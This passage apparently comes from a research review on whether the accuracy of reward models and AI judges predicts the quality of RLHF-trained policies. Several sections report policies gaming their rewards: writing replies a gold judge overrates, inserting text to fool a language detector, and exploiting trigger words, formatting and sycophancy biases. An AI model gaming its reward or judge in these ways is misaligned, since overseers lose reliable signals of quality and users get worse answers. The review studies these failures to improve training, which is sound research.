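Neither study had people evaluate the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using policies trained with nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring reply became the chosen reply, and a reply from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected reply. The researchers used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between replies from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes.

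The best policy had a rating of 1216, the starting model 1178 and the worst policy 1172. On the site's scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that users would prefer the best one about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, gave no improvement over the starting model.

Frick and colleagues compared a dozen ways of scoring a reward model. The best predictor of the policies' ratings was plain accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had labeled, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall. Scoring each reward model by its accuracy on its weakest types of prompt, instead of its average across all types, gave a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted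 the ratings less well, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

Accuracy may have predicted policy quality better here than in *RewardBench 2* because the same website supplied the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes. DPO also trained on a fixed set of replies from the starting model, so the policy had less opportunity to find new replies that the reward model overrated. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlation with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, so a small part of the correlation comes from reward models and voters both rating certain styles higher. With only nine reward models, the measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the best of many measures after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well that measure would predict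 new results.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models gave better policies than the most accurate ones. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older and much smaller language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied how long they trained each reward model to get a range of accuracies, such as 49% to 69% for relevance. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

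They suggest that highly accurate reward models lead the policy to overfit. But the reward models they used to evaluate the policies were only 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, so the scores may not show which policy was better. Only one reward model per task can be the most accurate, so with noisy results the best policy will often come from another one, even if accuracy helps on average. Longer training also changes the spread of a reward model's scores, and for relevance and completeness the best reward models gave more varied rewards. Razin and colleagues showed that variance alone can speed up learning.

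### Similar accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing a reply, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B, and reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, code and general tasks, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

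The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro check each judge's reasons against a reference explanation. In one of their examples, a judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. Such a judge would also reward bullet points in unsympathetic replies. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

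Across all the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.22–0.38 with policy results, depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92–0.96 for the share of pairs on which a judge chose correctly and for the right reason. However, they tested only a handful of judges and had trained two of them to do well on the new measure. RRM-32B also strongly affects the comparison. For the six other policies whose scores the paper lists, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the new measure. Accuracy therefore predicted results fairly well among closely related judges, but it did not predict that RRM-32B would ruin its policy.

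In a larger study, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold judge. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Their explanation is that some errors do no harm and others help. In their simplified policy, each reply has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the reply more probable. Training changes the score at this rate:

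rate = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose a mediocre reply has a probability of 10% and a reward of 0.8, an excellent one has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The excellent reply exceeds this average by more, but it is so rare that the policy's score for the mediocre reply grows about 90 times as fast. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre reply, which delays its move to the excellent one, and the paper proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre reply a low reward would avoid the delay.

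Partial credit can cause the same problem even though it ranks replies correctly. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only replies that followed both could teach it both.

The same formula implies that errors on very improbable replies have little effect at first. But in the exact solution to the training objective, such replies can still dominate if optimisation is strong enough. Shang and colleagues also tried a version of accuracy that ignores errors when the reward model scores all the rejected replies below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

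Benchmarks for narrower tasks give mixed results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two comparable test sets reached at most 0.14. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, in which case even 0.8 would not be statistically significant. For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between its scores and best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It scored the selected replies by their similarity to a counsellor's, which is a limited test of quality.

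### Cause, stronger optimisation and rare failures

The reward models in most of these studies differ not only in accuracy but also in size, training data and base model, which can affect the policy directly. In *RewardBench 2*, building a reward model on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tülu 3 raised its benchmark score but made the trained policy worse. A correlation across such different reward models, whether high or near zero, therefore doesn't show whether making one of them more accurate, with everything else fixed, would improve the policy.

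Each correlation also applies to a particular optimisation strength. In Xueru Wen and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, true quality kept rising with some reward models and fell with others as selection became stronger, so the ranking of reward models could depend on the strength of selection. A correlation measured after mild optimisation, such as one round of DPO, may not hold after a long run of reinforcement learning.

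Rare failures barely change a reward model's accuracy, just as they barely change a policy's win rate. If a reward model strongly favours a dangerous reply that is possible on only 0.1% of prompts, a benchmark with 1,865 prompts would include about two such prompts, and the error would lower the accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. The correlation across reward models would hardly change.

### Which replies to test on

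Evidence is mixed on whether accuracy is a better predictor when it is measured on replies from the policy that will be trained. Xueru Wen and colleagues built test sets from the replies of four models, including the one they were training. That model's own replies gave the highest rank correlation with PPO (0.65, compared with 0.53–0.60 for the other models' replies and 0.61 for RewardBench's original ones) but the lowest with best-of-N. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to the replies that the policy was most likely to write, but this didn't consistently help.

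The quality of the test replies mattered more than their source. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the test pairs compared a middling reply with a poor one, and PPO results when they compared a very good reply with a middling one. PPO changed the policy more, so its final result depended more on how the reward model ranked very good replies. Testing with five replies per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly.

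Some researchers also measure agreement after training, on the policy's new replies. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to improve models' recall of facts. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each short answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of six judges.

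| Judge | Agreement before | Agreement after | Correct answers rejected before | Correct answers rejected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (gave the reward) | 89% | 95% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% | 27% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with people rose by six points, although it should have fallen if the policy had learned to exploit that judge. Yang and colleagues suggest it rose because the trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to check. With 100 answers at each stage, the rise could also be due to chance.

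None of the judges accepted an answer that people considered wrong, so every disagreement was a correct answer that a judge had rejected. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement rate fell because the policy had improved. The judge rejected the same share of correct answers before and after training, but 64 of the later answers were correct, compared with 56 of the earlier ones, so the same share produced more disagreements.

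Agreement can fall further on open-ended tasks than on short factual answers, where a judge with a reference answer is hard to mislead. In the programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, even a judge that was always right would have agreed with the human evaluators less often after training, because the evaluators made more mistakes. In the failed run with RRM-32B, reward kept rising while test scores fell, which suggests that the judge increasingly rewarded worse replies. Lai and colleagues did not report the judge's agreement on those replies.

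Agreement can also stay stable when part of the rise in reward is noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the exact solution to the training objective raises the average of each but leaves their spreads unchanged. A reward model that is 75% accurate on pairs of the starting policy's replies is then also 75% accurate on pairs of the trained policy's replies, however strong the optimisation, even though half of the rise in reward is noise.

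The error appears only in comparisons between the two policies. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 1 the trained policy's reply is better than the starting policy's 76% of the time, but the reward model scores it higher 84% of the time. To detect this error, developers need human labels on pairs with one reply from each policy.

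## Experiments that change the judge and hold the rest of training fixed

To isolate the effect of the judge, researchers can change the judge and keep the starting policy, prompts and training algorithm the same. Measuring the result is harder, because people would have to rate every policy at many points in training. Most researchers therefore use a gold judge, a model whose verdicts they treat as correct.

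### The gold-judge design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as better. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each one using best-of-N or PPO. Because the gold judge defines quality, any gap between its score and a smaller model's score counts as the smaller model's error.

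As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The researchers chose this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

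Larger reward models and more labels gave higher peak gold scores. There was also weak evidence that two reward models with the same prediction error on held-out pairs led to the same gold score, whatever mix of size and data had produced that error. Performance on held-out pairs may therefore be a good guide when reward models differ in nothing else. A penalty for divergence only made training settle earlier, without raising the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence.

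Independent, normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that there must have been another kind of error. They attribute it mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

They also name two problems that their experiments leave out. The gold judge's labels may differ from what people want, and a policy may learn to manipulate its judge, though they thought their models were too weak to do this. Both problems appeared in a 2026 experiment with the same design.

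### Similar agreement, different policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring a reply with judges that score it immediately. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained the judges they compared, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to match its scores.

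The judges without reasoning learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score three points off still received 0.89. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted output.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training up to three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt, and ran for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

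The researchers measured agreement between numerical scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Multiplied by 100, alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Large differences in score lower it more than small ones.

| Judge | What it learned from | Agreement with gold judge (alpha × 100) | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
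|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Gold scores | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | Gold scores and the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold scores and reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores and reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores and shorter reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 85.1 | Collapsed |
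| 8B, reasoning | Gold scores only | 86.0 | Collapsed |

Three of these judges have agreement of 85.9 or 86.0, and the gold judge gave their policies high, mixed and low scores. The judge with the highest agreement, the 14B model with rubrics, also led to collapse. Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, so the reward during training did not indicate the collapse either.

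Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones allowed the gold score to peak higher and delayed its collapse, but none prevented the collapse. The researchers also tried four strengths of divergence penalty with the 14B judge, and the gold score collapsed with all of them. This fits the earlier finding that such a penalty doesn't raise the gold score a policy reaches at a given divergence.

In a smaller test, 8B judges compared two replies instead of scoring one. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the one with reasoning agreed on 94.8%. Again, the gold score collapsed for the policy trained with the first judge and rose for the policy trained with the second. The judge with higher agreement also trained the better policy by the gold judge's standard, but few developers would expect a judge with 90% agreement to ruin a policy.

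### What the gold judge missed

Yixin Liu and colleagues inspected 100 examples from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had consistently written replies that the gold judge overrated, rather than replies that helped users. These numbers therefore don't show that imitating a strong model's reasoning produces a judge that a policy can't exploit. The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges had risen slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies found such strategies late. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about replies designed to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions didn't solve the problem.

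The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and slightly below o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%. The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by exploiting the judge. The benchmark's judge, prompts and method of comparison all differ from those used in training, but these differences were not enough to expose the exploitation. The exploitation carried over less well in policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which scored lower on the benchmark.

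A second judge helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a result that nine leading judges together provided only about two independent votes.

These findings change how the table should be read, because a gold-judge experiment tests how well a judge reproduces the gold judge, including its mistakes. The judges without reasoning probably had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so the gold score fell when a policy exploited them. The judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning probably shared its weaknesses, so a policy that exploited them scored well with both. This would also explain why reasoning judges trained only on scores failed, although the study doesn't test the explanation directly. The policy can fail users in either case, but the gold score falls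 only when the gold judge doesn't share the weaknesses being exploited.

The same doubt applies to every result that depends on a gold judge, including those of Razin and colleagues and of Tao and Li. Many of those experiments used weaker optimisation, which gave the policy less opportunity to find replies that the gold judge overrates, but the gold scores alone can't rule out that it found some. Reading a sample of replies at the end of training takes little effort, and in this study it revealed a problem that two strong judges had missed.

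### Ratings, critiques and tied rewards

Even with a single judge, the wording of the question changes both the accuracy of the labels and the policy trained on them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied this with medical and scientific questions that each come with a rubric. The judge checks a reply against every criterion, and the reward is

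reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of the positive criteria)

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the policies on four test sets. Two policies, two judges and four test sets make 16 comparisons for each change to the question.

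In the first change, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false answers in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the 3B judge, ratings were more accurate in three of the four combinations but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

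The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer is that ratings produce fewer ties. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, here eight, and learns from how each reward compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. In an example from the paper, six replies have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs (53.6%) are tied. The average reward is 0.675, and the six tied replies each have an advantage of 0.47, while the other two have −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst reply, but it can't learn to prefer one of the six tied replies, even if that reply is much better than the other five. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns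 nothing from the prompt.

Ratings make ties less likely because they allow more possible rewards. With five criteria of equal weight, true/false answers can give six different rewards, while ratings from 0 to 10 can give 51. In the experiments, ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Ties are a practical example of the low reward variance that, according to the theorem, slows learning. A judge's accuracy on single criteria doesn't measure how often whole replies will tie.

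The evidence for better policies is weaker than it seems from "seven of eight". The table gives the percentage scores with GPT-OSS-20B as judge and their standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Policy | Test set | True/false | Rating 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HealthBench | 15.8 ± 1.4 | 16.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Medicine | 28.0 ± 0.5 | 28.5 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ResearchQA | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 40.2 ± 2.8 |
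| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Science | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench | 26.1 ± 0.4 | 26.9 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Medicine | 32.1 ± 0.4 | 32.6 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Science | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 1.1 |

The gap is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations in only three of the eight rows. The rows are also not independent, because each training run was scored on two test sets.

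The two accuracy figures also measure different things. For true/false answers, accuracy is the share that match the majority vote of three stronger models. For ratings, it is one minus the average distance from those models' mean rating, with distance measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that gives 8 where the mean is 10 loses 0.2, but answering "true" to express the same opinion would have counted as fully correct. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the change in measure.

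The second change was to the critique, a short explanation of the verdict, which the judge wrote before the verdict, after it or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict led to the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings. The advantage was clearest with the 3B judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

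Ties don't easily explain this result. With the 3B judge, writing the critique first produced the fewest ties in all four settings but never the best policy. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so asking for one should change little compared with asking for the verdict alone. Yet with the 3B judge, asking for the later critique led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons and equally good ones in the eighth. The wording of the request may have affected the verdicts, or some of the differences may be chance.

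The finding is compatible with the benefit of reasoning in Yixin Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their judges had been trained to reason by imitating a much stronger model, and the 8B judge's reasoning averaged 982 tokens, or roughly 700 words. The 3B model here wrote a brief explanation without such training.

In the third change, the judge assessed all of a rubric's criteria in one call instead of making a separate call for each. This saves computation, but accuracy fell in seven of eight settings and the policy improved in only six of 16 comparisons. The 3B judge became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. In one science run, the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. Those groups gave the policy no training signal, yet its score on RaR-Science fell only from 51.6% to 49.4%.

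Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge. Ratings did better on three of four test sets, and so did giving the verdict before the critique rather than after it. Handling all the criteria together did better on two. These results compare each run's best score from any point in training, which tends to favour the run whose scores fluctuate more.

### Random errors at a known rate

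Changing a judge or its prompt alters many labels at once, in ways that are hard to describe. Researchers can control the errors more precisely by starting with correct labels and corrupting a chosen share. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for summaries and helpful dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold judge to label pairs of outputs from a 770-million-parameter policy, made 5% to 50% of the labels wrong, and then trained the policy with DPO.

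The harm from additional label errors depended on how many labels were already wrong. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate against the supervised baseline by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% the trained policy still beat the baseline, and at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did slightly worse. Raising agreement from 50% to 60% therefore improves the policy much more than raising it from 80% to 90%. That would help explain why Lee and colleagues found so little difference between policies trained with small and large labelers, although they measured agreement against noisy human labels.

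Yang Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label error. They flipped labels purely at random, flipped them more often when the gold scores were close, or added random noise to each gold score before comparing the two scores. The three kinds did similar harm at equal error rates, and the researchers conclude that the rate matters rather than the type.

That conclusion holds only for errors like these. All three methods leave the better reply more likely to win in any given pair, and none favours a feature such as length, so their errors are random in the sense that matters for training. It is still somewhat surprising that errors concentrated on close pairs weren't less harmful than the others, since they were in Tao and Li's experiment. A stronger penalty for divergence didn't reduce the harm and sometimes increased it on summaries. This fits the theory, in which stronger optimisation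 can compensate for random errors.

More data can also compensate for noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues found that gains followed the same curve after about a third of the labels had changed, and they suggest that noisy labels only require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted had accuracy close to that of one trained on clean labels. When every label was random, accuracy on RewardBench fell to 53%, about chance. A systematic shift in the ratings had almost no effect. A shift that moves both replies' ratings by the same amount changes no comparison, so a systematic error does harm only when it affects some replies differently from others.

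The same question arises when the reward is a simple verdict of right or wrong, as in training on mathematics. Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability m, whatever the answer looks like. Right answers then earn 1 − m on average and wrong ones earn f, so the difference that training can use is

J = 1 − f − m

Gupta and Joshi describe theory and experiments in which learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Agreement rate can rank two checkers in the opposite order from J. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right. A checker with f = 5% and m = 50% gives the correct verdict 86% of the time and has a J of 0.45. One with f = 20% and m = 5% is correct only 83% of the time but has a J of 0.75, so it gives a stronger signal. If the policy improves until 80% of its answers are right, and each checker's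 f and m stay the same, the first checker's accuracy falls to 59% and the second's rises to 92%.

J doesn't fully determine how much harm errors do either. In one of the surveyed studies, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J. Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%.

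### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, injected random and systematic errors into a checker for decimal arithmetic. Each problem was a sum such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers knew the right answer and needed no gold judge. With a perfect checker, their two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, improved from about 20% to 90% correct.

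Random errors mostly delayed learning, and final accuracy was close to that of error-free training. Systematically rejecting right answers had much the same effect, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the OLMo model learned to insert text that confused the language detector, and arithmetic accuracy then recovered. The measure of quality counted only the final number, not whether the answer was readable or in English.

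Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. One checker accepted any reply containing the word "Certainly", and another did the same for "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for training without errors. The "python" checker did more damage because replies with that word tended to contain code followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word taught the model to stop calculating. Replies that began with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem.

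Egashira and colleagues measure this with the average true advantage of the replies that contain a pattern, before training on the faulty reward. This average is positive if those replies are right more often than other replies to the same question. When a pattern was common at the start and its average was negative, accuracy collapsed. When the average was positive, accuracy usually levelled off too low, because the policy soon earned full reward whether or not its answers were right. Rare patterns with a negative average tended to disappear before the policy could learn to exploit them.

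One of their tests shows most directly that a more accurate checker can produce a worse policy. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, for example anything from 90 to 110 when the correct answer was 100. A second version accepted errors on only one side, for example 100 to 110. It made strictly fewer mistakes, so it agreed with the truth more often at the start of training, but it trained a worse policy, particularly for OLMo. Errors in one direction push the policy to overestimate or underestimate, while errors in both directions leave it centred on the right answer.

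Using a perfect checker at some training steps helped, but how much depended on the rewarded pattern. Where the policy would otherwise have plateaued, using the checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to delay improvement rather than stop it. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

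These are artificial patterns in a simple task, and Egashira and colleagues note that a real judge may have several faults that interact. The studies that Gupta and Joshi review suggest that accuracy does matter when the differences are large. In one of them, judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, and judges with at least 92% improved it. Between these levels, much depends on whether the policy discovers a fault in the judge. In another study, researchers gave judges eight biases. The policies learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps, so a 50-step test would not have revealed any of this exploitation. The policies never exploited the other two biases.

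## Label biases traced into the behaviour of trained models

Tracing a bias from labels to behaviour requires three measurements: how strongly the labels favour a feature, how strongly the reward model favours it, and how much more often the policy produces it after training. Researchers have measured all three for length. For formatting, they added a known bias to the labels. For sycophancy, the best measurements start with the reward model, so the label bias is inferred. The best-known case in a deployed product has no published figures.

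### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the role of length using three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, and Stack ranks answers on technical forums by their upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions, for example to be helpful or unhelpful, and the label depends on which instruction produced each reply. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against it.

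| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer reply | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

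For the last row, they sorted replies into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose within bands, so almost all of the overall gain came from longer replies.

WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for length, but the replies of the policy trained on that dataset lengthened the most. One likely reason is that the reward model had learned little else. It matched 61.5% of the labels, and a rule that always picks the longer reply would match 55.7%. On Stack, the replies were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow. The effect of a label bias is therefore hard to predict from its size without also knowing how much else the reward model learned.

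Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models during training. On most pairs, the rewards for the two responses stayed close. When a reward model ranked a pair confidently, it usually favoured the longer response, even when that ranking was wrong.

A further experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards a reply only for being close to a target length. AlpacaFarm's simulated labelers preferred the resulting policies to the supervised baseline 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. They preferred the policies trained with learned reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. On RLCD, the learned reward model matched 80% of the labels and always choosing the longer reply matched 63%, yet the policies trained with the reward model and with the length formula did about equally well.

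Even if the simulated labelers favour length, that can't fully explain why the policy trained on the length formula did well. On WebGPT, its replies averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight baseline replies gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy discouraged repetition, so the trained policy had to add length by describing things more fully.

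### Lists and bold text

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of replies that differed in only one formatting feature, with 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with links 87%, with emojis 87% and with a list 76%. People voting in Chatbot Arena also tended to choose replies with bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and showed no preference for emojis or links.

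To measure how many biased labels it takes to bias a reward model, the researchers took pairs scored by GPT-4 and removed every reply containing the formatting feature being tested. They then added a few pairs in which a reply with that formatting always beat the same reply without it. The original dataset had about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
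|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even if every added label were wrong, the agreement rate of the whole dataset would fall by at most 0.7 points. As with the biased judge in the earlier two-judge example, the effect depends on the labels for pairs that differ in the feature, and here all of those labels favoured the formatted reply. This makes the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary data, which would also contain pairs where the plain reply wins.

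The researchers next trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies against these reward models. DPO made bold text and lists more common, and the reward model with a bold bias increased bold text the most. Even the reward model without any added pairs raised the share of formatted replies, although it only slightly preferred bold text and had almost no preference for lists.

Training methods that keep collecting new replies amplified the bias further. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new replies in each round and the reward model labels them. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much formatting as one trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000, and formatting increased in later rounds. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. Labelling more of the same policy's replies apparently had little effect, whereas new replies gave the policy more chances to exploit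 the reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding formatting is usually easier than improving content.

### Where reward models and people disagree

A model's preference for lists is a bias only if people don't share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' preferences for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 replies to contain more of it. They then had the model rewrite those versions to remove the feature, so that both replies in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the widely used Skywork dataset.

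The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for lists. The reward models chose the reply with a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's.

The training labels explain part of this gap. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one reply used jargon, that reply was chosen 54.4% of the time. Yet in the controlled pairs, where jargon was added to an otherwise similar reply, people liked the version with jargon less. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in ordinary data occur alongside other qualities. A knowledgeable answer may use more technical terms, and people may choose it for the knowledge. The reward model can then learn to reward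 the terms, even though no labeler was biased towards them.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. On questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, these judges chose the more sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. The study trained no policies, so it doesn't show how sycophantic a policy trained on these judges' labels would be.

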